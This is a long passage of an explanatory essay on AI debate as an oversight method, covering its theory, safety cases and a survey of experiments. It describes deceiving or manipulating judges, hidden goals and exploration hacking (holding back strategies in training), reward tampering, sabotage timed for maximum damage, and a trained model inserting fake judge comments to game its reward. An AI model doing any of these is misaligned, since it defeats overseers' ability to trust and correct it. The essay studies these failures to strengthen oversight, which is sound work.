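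Even an oracle that instantly finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far isn't enough in general to keep regret low. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that an efficient learner's total regret can still be about √N, which is 10¹⁵⁰ here. But if the oracle adds random noise to the score of every option before picking the best one, regret over T rounds grows only in proportion to √(T ln N). Ignoring a constant factor, average regret falls to 0.01 after about seven million rounds. The noise helps because it makes the player less predictable, as in rock-paper-scissors.

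This result suggests that the number of possible sentences doesn't necessarily prevent training from reaching an equilibrium. However, it assumes the oracle, and in a debate about the factors of RSA-2048, the best reply may be too hard for anyone to find.

Early in training, Alice may get away with lies that a better Bob would catch. This is a failure in practice, and self-play partly corrects it, because each debater only has to beat an equally weak opponent and the two improve together. But if the game also has a dishonest equilibrium, early lies could lead training to settle there. That failure would come from the rules, and a protocol whose every equilibrium gives correct answers would prevent it.

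Training may also give a model a goal other than winning. In the comments on Kovařík's post *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, one reader imagined a judge who picks the winner by pressing a button that sends a current through a wire. One debater might learn the goal of having the button pressed, and the other the goal of having no current in the wire. These goals conflict in every training debate, but both are met if the debaters persuade the judge to cut the wire and then press the button. Kovařík replied that any advanced AI system could have goals like these, and that developers shouldn't rely on the other debater to deal with them.

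A model with other aims might also avoid trying certain winning strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Exploration Hacking* that it is a possible failure mode for sufficiently capable language models. By the test above, it is a failure in practice because ideal debaters aim only to win, but it may be much harder to fix than some failures in principle.

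### Words and judges

In the iceberg debates, the dishonest debater used one word in two senses, so each step of the argument seemed true on its own. Buhl and colleagues point out that people might miss the change of meaning even if they judged every leaf of the tree. Better debaters don't solve this, so when debates use ordinary language, it is a failure in principle for any protocol that checks leaves separately. Cross-examination is meant to prevent it, but prover-estimator debate doesn't penalise such inconsistencies. If we require fixed meanings, as Harth did, it becomes a failure in practice.

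A debater might also manipulate the judge instead of arguing. Irving and colleagues thought it unlikely that one short sentence could take control of a person, so they proposed keeping statements short enough that Alice would need many of them. Bob could then win by pointing out what she was doing. In Harth's game, though, Bob can only point at Alice's statements, and she decides when the debate ends. Harth strongly suspected that running the game literally would be disastrous. He thought the judge would at least need a way to stop the debate early, and Bob would probably need a way to accuse Alice of manipulation.

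Harth noted that strict rules make it possible to prove more about the game but limit what Bob can do when Alice ignores the spirit of the rules. Letting Bob speak freely helps only if protecting a judge is about as easy as manipulating one, and Kovařík noted that this may be false even when the debaters are copies of each other. With a human judge, manipulation is therefore a failure in principle, and more capable debaters make it worse. The theorems avoid it by replacing the human judge with a formal procedure.

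The same goes for judges with systematic biases, because ideal debaters will find and exploit those biases. Developers can reduce the problem by choosing and training judges well, or by using debate only for questions that people judge reliably.

### Rewards that are not strictly opposed

Kovařík's post is mainly about well-meant changes to the rewards, such as penalising both debaters when a debate is inconclusive. Suppose Bob has an even chance of winning and notices a fatal flaw in Alice's answer that is hard to explain. If he mentions it, there is a 10 per cent chance that he confuses the judge. If the judge is not confused, Bob's chance of winning rises to 55 per cent. A win is worth 1 point and a loss 0.

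If a confused judge declares a draw and each debater gets half a point, mentioning the fatal flaw gives Bob an average of 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545 points. He gets 0.5 by keeping quiet, so he mentions it. If both debaters instead get nothing when the judge is confused, mentioning it gives him an average of only 0.495, so he keeps quiet.

With the changed rewards, this is a failure in principle, because Bob will still hide the flaw even if he plays perfectly. The remedy is to keep the rewards strictly opposed. Irving and colleagues also considered a debater who breaks into the software that runs the debate and changes the rewards so that both sides always win. This is a failure in practice, and it calls for better security.

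### Correct answers chosen to do harm

Many tasks have more than one correct answer, and an AI system with harmful aims could choose the ones that serve those aims. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) calls this the exploitable search problem. For example, a system might give sound advice about which experiments to run but consistently leave out things its users have overlooked. This can happen even if every debate ends with the right verdict, so it is a failure in principle of any protocol that rewards only correctness.

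They propose a second game to make Alice's choices less useful to her:

1. Bob secretly picks a test that marks some possible answers as harmful.
2. Alice gives an answer. If it passes Bob's test, she wins.
3. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar answer that passes and does the task about as well.

If there are 1,000 equally good ways to write a program, and ten of them would help a later attack, Alice would like to pick one of those ten. But if she does so regularly, Bob can learn to mark them. With unlimited computing power, in equilibrium she chooses evenly among all 1,000, so she picks one of the ten only 1 per cent of the time. More generally, Pfau and Irving assume that every harmful answer has a harmless one near it that scores about as well, and conclude that at least half of Alice's answers will be harmless.

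Half is a low standard, and they call it a weak goal themselves. One commenter objected that Bob could choose tests that mark *harmless* answers, which would push an otherwise well-behaved Alice towards harmful ones. The reply was that giving only harmless answers should already be close to choosing evenly, so Alice would lose little by doing so. That is plausible when harmful answers are rare, as in the programming example, but the game doesn't guarantee that they are. It is also unclear how well the game works when the debaters have limited computing power.

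Ordinary debate can still help with part of the problem. If people would recognise the omission once somebody pointed it out, Bob can win by mentioning it, provided the question also covers whether the advice is complete. Debate does not help in this way when a harm is too subtle for people to recognise even after the best possible explanation.

### Two questions about safety

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Irving suggested a way to organise these problems. A debate is a shortcut through a much larger computation, in which people would judge every leaf of the tree. If each claim has five parts and the tree has ten levels, that means almost ten million judgments, while a debate needs only one path. Irving therefore asked:

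- If people evaluated the whole tree, would the result be safe, and would it stay safe if they made small errors?
- Does training by debate produce that result, or one that differs from it only by such small errors?

Biased judges, words with two meanings and answers that don't break down into checkable steps can make the full evaluation unsafe, so a better shortcut wouldn't fix them. Obfuscated arguments, exploration hacking and training that stops too early are problems with the shortcut. For example, people would find the flaw in an obfuscated argument if they checked every leaf.

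This division differs from the one between principle and practice. Obfuscation is a problem with the shortcut, but it is also a failure in principle for debaters with equal, limited power, because no amount of training under the old rules removes it. Irving's first question is easy to overlook because the theorems mostly concern his second.

### Where the theorems enter a safety case

A *safety case* is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. In one version, it has 12 hours to do what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages research, for instance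 by reporting false results.

The argument makes four main claims: training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game; the agent is rarely wrong when the debaters are close to equilibrium; its error rate stays low while the company uses it; and errors this rare can't cause a disaster. The table shows what would support the premises behind these claims.

| Premise | Support |
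|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can reach an equilibrium | A theorem |
| Training has settled down | Further training brings little improvement, and the outputs look reasonable |
| The debaters have no much better strategies left to find | Methods that nobody has yet developed |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as the whole tree | A theorem |
| The whole tree gives true answers | Theoretical arguments and trial debates with people |
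| Small errors don't change those answers | Left blank |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued debate training |
| So few errors can't cause a disaster | Analysis of how sabotage could work |

Theorems therefore support only two of these eight premises, and that support is weaker than it looks. The sketch lets Bob use a polynomial factor more computing power than Alice, and the bound for prover-estimator debate shows that such a factor can be far too large in practice. Proving that an equilibrium exists also doesn't show that training can find it. The best evidence Buhl and colleagues offer that training can do so is that equilibria are easy to compute in games small enough to write out as a table, but a debate is too large to write out that way.

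They call the lack of protection against exploration hacking a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice after training and continue to train Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the debaters weren't holding back. But if Bob has the same hidden aims as Alice, he may hold back during the extra training too.

The last premise limits where a company could use the argument. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and is wrong in at most 1 per cent of them, it can take about ten bad actions. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the agent saves these for when they would do the most damage. The argument therefore works only where sabotage would take clearly more than ten bad actions, which excludes settings where one mistake could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues also define honesty as giving correct answers, so the agent might still mislead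 people with true statements. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate such statements over time, but doesn't rule it out.

Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case guides how people reduce risks throughout a system's life. Following that practice for debate would mean using the gaps in the argument to decide what to build, instead of collecting evidence once the system is finished.

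### Why the distinction matters

A practical failure calls for engineering, such as more training, better security or a larger pool of opponents, while a failure in principle requires researchers to change the protocol or claim less for it. Mistaking one for the other may make things worse. For example, more training under the old rules would probably make Alice better at producing obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate changes the rules to address such arguments, and it also claims less, since it guarantees honest debaters a win only when their arguments are stable.

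We can learn little about real systems from many of the positive results on ideal debate, because no real system approaches the ideal. A proof that unlimited debaters can refute every lie doesn't show that a language model can refute even one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues themselves call unlimited computing power too strong an assumption, and in 2025 Barnes was less excited about pure theory than about experiments or work that combines the two.

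Theorists have partly addressed this problem by changing what the ideal assumes. A theorem that only requires Bob to have somewhat more computing power than Alice can apply to weak models as well as strong ones, and developers can influence whether the condition holds. Negative results can also be useful when their assumptions favour the protocol. For example, Li and colleagues' lower bound assumes the checker can see Alice's whole tree at once, so a real judge who sees less can't do better.

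A theorem can also state how close to the ideal a system has to be. For example, the corrected prover-estimator theorem requires that neither debater could gain more than a set amount by changing strategy. But to check this, developers would have to know how much the debaters could gain from strategies that training never tried.

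## Why experiments cannot directly settle the ideal case

Claims about ideal debate concern the best possible play, but an experiment shows only the play that took place. Suppose two copies of a language model debate 400 questions, each with two possible answers. The researchers know the right answers, but the judges don't. Without a debate, the judges pick the right answer 60 per cent of the time. The researchers want to know whether an honest debater would win if both debaters played optimally. There are six reasons to doubt that this experiment could settle the question, whether or not the debates make the judges more accurate, and each is open to some objection.

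### Nobody has an optimal debater

Researchers have to use the models available, and nobody knows how far those models are from optimal play. Harth's theorem does not apply to them. A weaker Alice and a weaker Bob distort the result in opposite directions, and nobody has established which effect is larger, so we can't tell whether the experiment makes debate look better or worse than it would in the ideal case.

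Researchers could instead compare weak and strong debaters to see whether judges do better as debaters improve. Julian Michael described results of this kind in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* and took them as evidence that further training would keep helping. This is probably the most relevant evidence that experiments with whole debates can give, but the trend could reverse once debaters are good enough to find the judge's rare mistakes or write obfuscated arguments.

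It is also hard to tell when debaters have stopped improving. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model to debate mathematics problems in front of a weaker model. (RLAIF is training on ratings from another AI system.) Because the win rate between two copies can stay constant while both change their strategies, they matched each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. This can show that training has levelled off, but a better strategy may still exist. In their experiment, the reward for one debater, Bob, stopped rising fairly early, yet when they trained Bob separately with the right answers, it learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately.

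### A breakdown may exist that nobody has found

The factored cognition hypothesis requires only that a breakdown of the correct answer *exists*, so debaters' failure to produce one in an experiment doesn't refute it. But if someone writes out a complete tree and the judges can verify every leaf, that confirms the hypothesis for that question.

We should be suspicious of a hypothesis that no failure can refute. If capable people and models search for years for a way to break down some kind of answer and never find one, that is at least some evidence that none exists. Developers also need their own system to be able to find these breakdowns, and repeated failures are strong evidence that it can't.

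Harth and Shah discussed a similar problem in Ought's experiments on people. Harth observed that, on Shah's view, iterated amplification could work even if nobody could ever demonstrate it with human participants. For example, a group of people with limited time who haven't read a textbook might never solve its hardest exercise. Shah agreed. He didn't expect a small number of people to succeed without additional tricks, and he didn't think Ought did either. Ought had talked from early on about getting larger trees by automating how questions are split up or by reusing stored strategies.

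Shah thought that Ought had chosen experiments that would help make a case for safety if they succeeded, rather than ones that would rule out factored cognition if they failed. This explains why Ought talked about such hard tasks. Failure at one of them would be even weaker evidence about debate, where the judge doesn't have to work out how to break the task down.

### Lies that nobody has tried

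Soundness is a claim about every dishonest strategy, but an experiment can test only some of them. Suppose a dishonest debater loses all 100 debates in an experiment. If she had a 3 per cent chance of winning each one, she would still have about a 5 per cent chance of losing all 100. The usual 95 per cent upper confidence limit on her win rate is therefore about 3 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 debates without a win.

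At a win rate of 3 per cent, the liar would win 30,000 of a million training debates, and training would reinforce whatever it did to win them. The limit also applies only to the debaters in the test, so a better liar could win more often.

Cryptographers trust ciphers partly because skilled people have tried for years to break them and failed. Debate could earn trust in the same way if its testers are skilled and have strong reasons to win. But cipher testers are often about as capable as the attackers the cipher has to keep out, whereas debate has to withstand systems that may be much better at arguing than any tester.

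A dishonest win doesn't refute soundness either, since a better Bob might have had a good reply. The win is evidence about the ideal case only if someone can argue that no Bob within the stated limits could have done better. Researchers came to take obfuscated arguments seriously in this way, after the tactic came up in debates between people and the comparison with factoring explained why more practice might not help Bob.

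### Questions without an answer key

Researchers want to use debate for questions whose answers nobody can confirm, so they can't count how many verdicts are correct. Michael described the usual workaround, *sandwiching*, in which researchers choose questions that experts can answer but the judges can't, then test whether debate brings the judges up to the experts' level. If it does, the same method might help experts answer questions beyond their own ability.

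This extrapolation is reasonable if both kinds of question are hard for the same reasons, but the reasons may differ. People have already found a way to settle questions with known answers, so those answers may break down into checkable steps more easily than most. Kenton and colleagues also warn that when a question has no objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from reasoning that only seems plausible.

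### A gap in access or a gap in ability

Many experimenters give the debaters an advantage by hiding a text from the judge. In the experiments Michael described, the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the judge saw only what they said about it, including certified quotations. This creates a gap in *access*, because the judge could have answered most of the questions by reading the story. Ideal debate is supposed to bridge a gap in *ability*, where the judge could read everything the debaters have read and still not know the answer.

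Researchers may therefore misread a good result. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage in these experiments is smaller when the judge can see the text, which they take to suggest that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than checking it better. Certified quotations also settle disputes in a way that is often impossible in other domains. For example, two debaters can agree on every pixel of a scan and still disagree about whether it shows a tumour.

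Still, access is part of the problem that debate is meant to solve. A judge with one minute has practically no access to most of a large program, even if all of it is on the screen. The theorems about how few bits a judge has to read are also about finding the right place to look. An experiment that hides a story from the judge tests this part fairly well, but it doesn't test whether the judge can understand the last disputed step, because almost anyone can understand a sentence from a short story.

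Experimenters can instead try to create a gap in ability. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a strong model argue both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and hid nothing from the judges. Most of the judges were less capable models, and the rest were people without expertise in these subjects. The judges also gave their answers before the debate, so that debate would not get credit for what they already knew.

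This is closer to the intended use, but it is hard to say how large the gap was. Carro and colleagues ranked the models by general benchmarks, which they acknowledge are a limited measure. The people probably lacked knowledge more than the ability to follow the arguments. Kenton and colleagues also point out that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, while people judging a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways.

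### Where to put the blame

If debate doesn't help in an experiment, the debaters may have argued badly, the judges may have read carelessly, training may have stopped too early, or the protocol may have rewarded the wrong behaviour. Some of these problems don't count against the ideal case, because better debaters and more training would remove them.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. When both conditions fail, a disappointing result is weak evidence against the rules of debate. The choice of judge can also change the conclusion. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges became more accurate after a debate, while results for weaker models as judges were mixed.

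The problem may be the question itself rather than the protocol. If every argument for the right answer is fragile, the lower bound that Li and colleagues proved means switching to another protocol of the same black-box kind wouldn't help much.

Researchers can narrow down the cause of a wrong verdict by changing one component at a time. They can show the same transcripts to experts, and if the experts reach the right verdict, the judges probably missed something in them. If the transcripts mislead the experts too, researchers can ask them to write a better reply for the honest side. But if nobody can think of one, one could still argue that an ideal debater would have.

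### One experiment with two possible results

Suppose the judges' accuracy in the experiment with 400 questions rises from 60 to 80 per cent. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large improvement, so these debates must have helped these judges. But better liars might bring the figure down. The judges also get 80 questions wrong. Accuracy would be higher with ideal debaters if the honest debater overlooked a good reply on most of those questions, but it might be lower if the liar was exploiting a bias in the judges.

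Now suppose accuracy stays at 60 per cent. That would be evidence against using these models with these judges, but it wouldn't refute the claim about ideal debate, because an ideal honest debater might have found explanations that these models missed.

Both results can still be weak evidence, because a large improvement may be only somewhat more likely if ideal debate works than if it doesn't. To take invented numbers, suppose someone thinks ideal debate is as likely to work as not. She expects a large improvement in this experiment with probability 60 per cent if ideal debate works, and 40 per cent if it doesn't. Seeing a large improvement should raise her probability that ideal debate works from 50 to 60 per cent, and not seeing one should lower it to 40 per cent.

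### Testing one premise at a time

Researchers can often learn more by testing a theorem's premises separately. They can ask experts to write out debate trees and have judges check every leaf, or compare a judge's answers with those of a larger team that has more time. They can also estimate ρ by taking arguments from real scientific reviews and working out how many errors each conclusion would survive. If a premise is false for some kind of question, the theorem doesn't apply there, however good the debaters are.

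In small games, researchers don't need to find optimal debaters, because a computer can work out the optimal play. Suppose a debate has ten moves, and at each move a debater chooses between two prepared statements. Researchers could have people judge all 1,024 possible transcripts, then work backwards from the verdicts to find which debater wins under optimal play. This would be an ideal debate with human judges, and it would show whether a liar can force a win by exploiting the judges' mistakes.

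The drawback is that the debaters can only use statements written in advance, so neither can invent a new trick. The question is also small enough to answer without a debate, and a judge who does well in the game may do badly when the debaters can say anything.

Formally verified mathematics can provide an answer key for much harder questions. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a theorem has a valid proof, while the debaters argue about the theorem in ordinary language. The judge sees neither the formal proof nor Lean's result. This creates a gap in ability between the debaters and the judge, but researchers can still count the judge's wrong verdicts.

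However, most mathematical proofs are too fragile for the newer protocols to accept, so mathematics is a poor guide to how those protocols would handle scientific evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove all their mathematical claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate only for their other claims. If developers did this, they would no longer use debate for mathematical questions, which have the best answer keys.

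An answer key can also change the judge's task. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. A flawed solution can still end in the right answer, so a judge who noticed a mistake might have had to solve the problem themselves. That is much harder than checking one disputed step, which is all the judge has to do in most of the theory.

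### Reading success off Alice's payoff

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a test that needs no answer key. They say that after training with prover-estimator debate, developers can read off whether it has succeeded by looking at Alice's expected payoff. In the earlier example, where ρ is 4 and Alice breaks questions down three times, honesty with stable arguments guarantees her an average of 1/256 of a point. Rearranging the theorem's bound on her payoff against a good enough Bob gives

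share of correct answers ≥ 256 × (average payoff − η),

where η is Bob's margin, as before. If Alice averages 0.95/256 of a point and η is 0.01/256, she must be right about at least 94 per cent of the questions.

This would be extremely useful, since developers can observe payoffs but not correctness. However, the inequality holds only if Bob is at least as good as the Bob in the proof. Because a whole point is at stake in the judge's round, Alice gains about 1/256 of a point if she can exploit an average error of just 0.4 percentage points in Bob's final probability. That is as much as she gets for always being right. A high payoff may therefore mean either that Alice is honest or that Bob is slightly too weak.

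The proof doesn't help developers recognise a good enough Bob. Buhl and colleagues suggested freezing Alice and training Bob further, but if Alice's payoff doesn't fall, developers learn only that this training found no better strategy for Bob.

The test also uses human judgment as its standard of truth. In the theorem, the correct answer is the one that follows from people's answers at the leaves. If people share a bias, Alice can earn the full payoff by agreeing with it.

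A low payoff has more possible explanations. Alice may be giving wrong answers, or right answers that she supports with unstable arguments or with sub-questions she can't answer. Training may also have stopped too far from equilibrium. Developers know they shouldn't rely on the guarantee, but they don't know which of these is the cause.

Payoffs this small are also hard to measure. In the earlier example with five claims and one hidden flaw, Alice's payoff in the judge's round has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With that much variation, developers would need about 170,000 debates to distinguish an average of 1/256 from half that amount, even if they accepted a difference of two standard errors. If a model replaces the human judge to save time, the payoff measures agreement with the model instead of with the human.

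In other games, a player can earn a good payoff while giving bad answers. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model to convince a judge without an opponent, its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Lechner and colleagues prove that even with an opponent, Alice's losses don't bound the number of wrong answers if both debaters only minimise their worst-case losses. Prover-estimator debate can avoid this problem, but only if Bob plays well enough against Alice.

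### How high to set the standard

In the 2025 comments on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes and Irving discussed what experiments on debate should aim for. Many researchers test whether judges do significantly better with debate than with *consultancy*, a baseline in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Barnes preferred to test whether a protocol gets the correct answer "with very high reliability", using well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She argued that testing for a significant difference requires so many debates that each one has to be cheap and shallow.

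To have a good chance of detecting an improvement in judges' accuracy from 60 to 65 per cent, researchers need about 1,500 debates and 1,500 consultancies. If a judge spends an hour on each, as some did in the early physics debates, that takes about 3,000 hours. Even a clear improvement to 65 per cent would be far too little for a safety argument.

If the researchers instead require 99 per cent accuracy, they can quickly reject a protocol that gives the wrong verdict in three debates out of ten, because it has a 97 per cent chance of giving at least one wrong verdict in the first ten. They can then spend the rest of their time studying what went wrong. Accepting a protocol takes longer, since they need about 300 debates without a wrong verdict to be 95 per cent confident that it meets the standard. They would also have to repeat the test with stronger debaters.

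Irving agreed with Barnes. He thought later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments, and that there had been too little detailed empirical work on the problem. He hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to probe for such arguments. Barnes had first noticed the problem in a single debate about two water pipes, which would have been one data point in a comparison with a baseline.

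## What the experiments so far can and cannot show

Most experiments on debate have tested whether judges do better with it than without it, and few have come near the reliability that Barnes asked for. The experiments also approximate different parts of the ideal case. In the oldest one, the debaters played almost perfectly but could show the judge only six pixels.

### Six pixels of a digit

In an experiment from Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper, two debaters see a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. The honest debater names the right digit and the other names a wrong one. They take turns revealing one bright pixel each until the judge has seen six. The judge is a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from six random bright pixels, which it does with 59.4 per cent accuracy. When the debaters choose the pixels, it picks the honest debater's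 digit for 88.9 per cent of images. With four pixels, the figures are 48.2 and 85.2 per cent.

These figures aren't quite comparable, because the judge picks from ten digits in the first case and two in the second. Irving and colleagues also tried a version in which the liar doesn't name a digit and wins if the judge picks any wrong one. With six pixels, the honest debater won 74.4 per cent of the time, which is still well above 59.4 per cent even though a liar chose half the pixels. Making the liar commit to one answer at the start accounts for the rest of the improvement.

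The debaters could play near-optimally because they could consult the judge. Before each move, a search program tried 10,000 continuations and looked up the judge's verdict on them. A digit with 150 bright pixels has about 10¹³ ways to reveal six of them in order, so the search covers only part of the game at first, but by the last move it can try every pixel. Debaters with a human judge can't do this, because they would need that person's verdict on thousands of imaginary debates.

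The experiment therefore tests whether a nearly optimal liar can exploit an imperfect judge's mistakes. The liar managed this on about one image in nine, mostly by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules cause this. Debaters can reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater can't show that the image lacks part of an 8. Better play wouldn't solve this, but letting debaters reveal dark pixels might. We can infer much less about debates in words, where claims can be vague and debaters have to break them into parts.

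### Stories that the judge has not read

Many of the experiments from 2022 to 2024 that hid a story from the judge used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. These experiments test debate when the judge has less information than the debaters, not when the judge is less capable.

The first results came from two studies that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, which tested one-turn and two-turn debates between people. Kenton and colleagues report that neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

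Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with much more effort. They hired many members of New York University's debating team, who came in for several hours a week over several months. A talk on this research, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, reports that judges were about 84 per cent accurate in the later stages. This was about ten percentage points higher than with a single adviser, and the debates were only 68 per cent as long as the single-adviser sessions.

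The judges were free to remain undecided, but they confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7 per cent of the questions. That is a high rate for people with months of practice. The dishonest debaters were also students, not systems trained on millions of debates. A model trained to win would learn to do more of whatever misled these judges.

Other researchers used the same stories to test whether better debaters make the judge more accurate. Radhakrishnan described one such project in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. A version of the language model Claude 2 wrote a single essay for each side, and another version acted as the judge. Training raised the debaters' rating by 100 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so a trained debater should beat an untrained one about 64 per cent of the time. The judge's accuracy also rose but was still not very high. The judge assessed the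 whole exchange instead of one disputed step, so the project didn't test whether answers break down into a debate tree.

Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges became more accurate as debaters became better at winning, and less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, then trained a debater through self-play and measured its skill by its win rate against versions of itself from other stages of training. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that debate was the only method they tried in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. These results support the premise that good play favours the truth, at least for debaters at these skill levels and questions that a quotation can settle.

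### Why researchers compare debate with a single adviser

A judge who reads quotations from a story learns something even if nobody argues about them. If researchers compared debate only with guessing, they would wrongly credit the opponent with that improvement too. Consultancy is a better baseline because the judge still has one well-informed adviser but no opponent. Consultancy also resembles ordinary training on human feedback, where a model learns to convince a rater and nobody objects.

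Since the adviser usually has to defend the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes the adviser does no better than chance. Michael says that the AI judge in the experiments by Khan and colleagues believed the adviser about 90 per cent of the time. If it did so whether the adviser was right or wrong, its accuracy was

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 per cent,

and debate only had to beat a coin toss.

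This baseline can make debate look better than it is. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of questions right when it chooses its own answers. A judge who simply trusts it is then right 80 per cent of the time, so debate could raise accuracy from 50 per cent under consultancy to 70 per cent and still do worse than trusting the model. Elasky and colleagues therefore use *open consultancy*, in which the adviser defends the answer it chose. But if developers suspect that a model may try to deceive them, an adviser that has to lie half the time may be the more relevant comparison.

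### Judges who can see the whole problem

The results were less encouraging when researchers hid nothing from the judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had weak models judge strong ones on mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy than in the experiments with hidden stories, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The researchers also used GPQA, a set of science problems on which experts from other fields do badly even after searching the web for half an hour. Debate didn't help on GPQA, where the gap in ability is close to the one debate is supposed to bridge.

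Elasky and colleagues found clearer gains in 2026, using 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles. One model gave an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge who approves everything does badly.

Debate raised this score by 14 and 16 percentage points over open consultancy for the two pairs of models that worked on puzzles. Of the three pairs that worked on programming, one gained 7 or 14 points depending on the prompt, and the other two gained nothing. Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers.

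Removing all the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all of the effect came from one criticism. The theorems get most of their power from following a dispute through many rounds, and this experiment gives no evidence that the later rounds matter. The problems may have been too small to need later rounds, since a single failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong. The game also wasn't zero-sum, because the critic could agree with the answer and both debaters could win.

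### Judges who start with the wrong belief

A judge's mistakes are more dangerous if they come from a firm belief that a liar can exploit. Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 people as judges and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, and each person judged only one question. The researchers aimed for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

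Before the debate, 41.3 per cent of judges chose the correct answer from two options, and afterwards 57.6 per cent did. With a single adviser, the share fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The rise after debate is statistically significant, so debate probably corrected some false beliefs.

But an accuracy of 57.6 per cent is close to guessing. The 507 people were split across five experiments, and with about 100 judges in each, the margin of error puts the true figure between about 48 and 67 per cent. After the sessions, the debate group was only about nine points ahead of the adviser group, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. But they report a p-value of 1.0 for this rise, which gives the claim no statistical support.

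Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. This fits the idea that a group can correct individual mistakes when its members don't all make the same ones. But when similar judges discussed their answers, judges in the minority who started out right gave up their answer more often than those who started out wrong corrected theirs. The opposite happened in more diverse groups.

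The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though chance could explain that fall. In an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges. However, a model told to hold a false belief may still have correct information from its training, so it may be easier to correct than a person who really holds that belief.

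*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that people may also defer to a system simply because they think it knows more than they do. Debate has an advantage over a single adviser here, because a judge can't defer to two equally capable systems that contradict each other.

### Training on debates

The theorems are about which behaviour a game rewards, so they matter most when models learn from the results of debates. In the 2026 mathematics debates by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters were copies of a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. Bob wrote one short criticism of each of Alice's solutions, and his reward was the share of the judge's votes that Alice didn't get.

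When they trained Alice without Bob, she learned to trick the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or an opponent. Less than a third of the way through training, she was doing this in about 90 per cent of her solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, Alice didn't develop these tricks, and the judge kept its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer.

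Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without Bob. When a program rewarded her using the correct answers, it reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. After the peak, her accuracy held up with debate but declined without Bob. This difference matters more than the one between the peaks, because developers who have no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

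The two-point difference between the peaks is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues compared four combined debate runs, which had different settings, with three runs without Bob, and they had only one run with the correct answers. They estimate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

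Debate worked only with a limit on the length of Bob's criticisms. Without one, he wrote more and more, and because the judge was biased towards long answers, he soon won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped him from explaining subtle errors in full. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. They also mention another 2026 experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which Alice's accuracy rose while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. These debaters were far from optimal, yet they had already found biases that an ideal liar would exploit.

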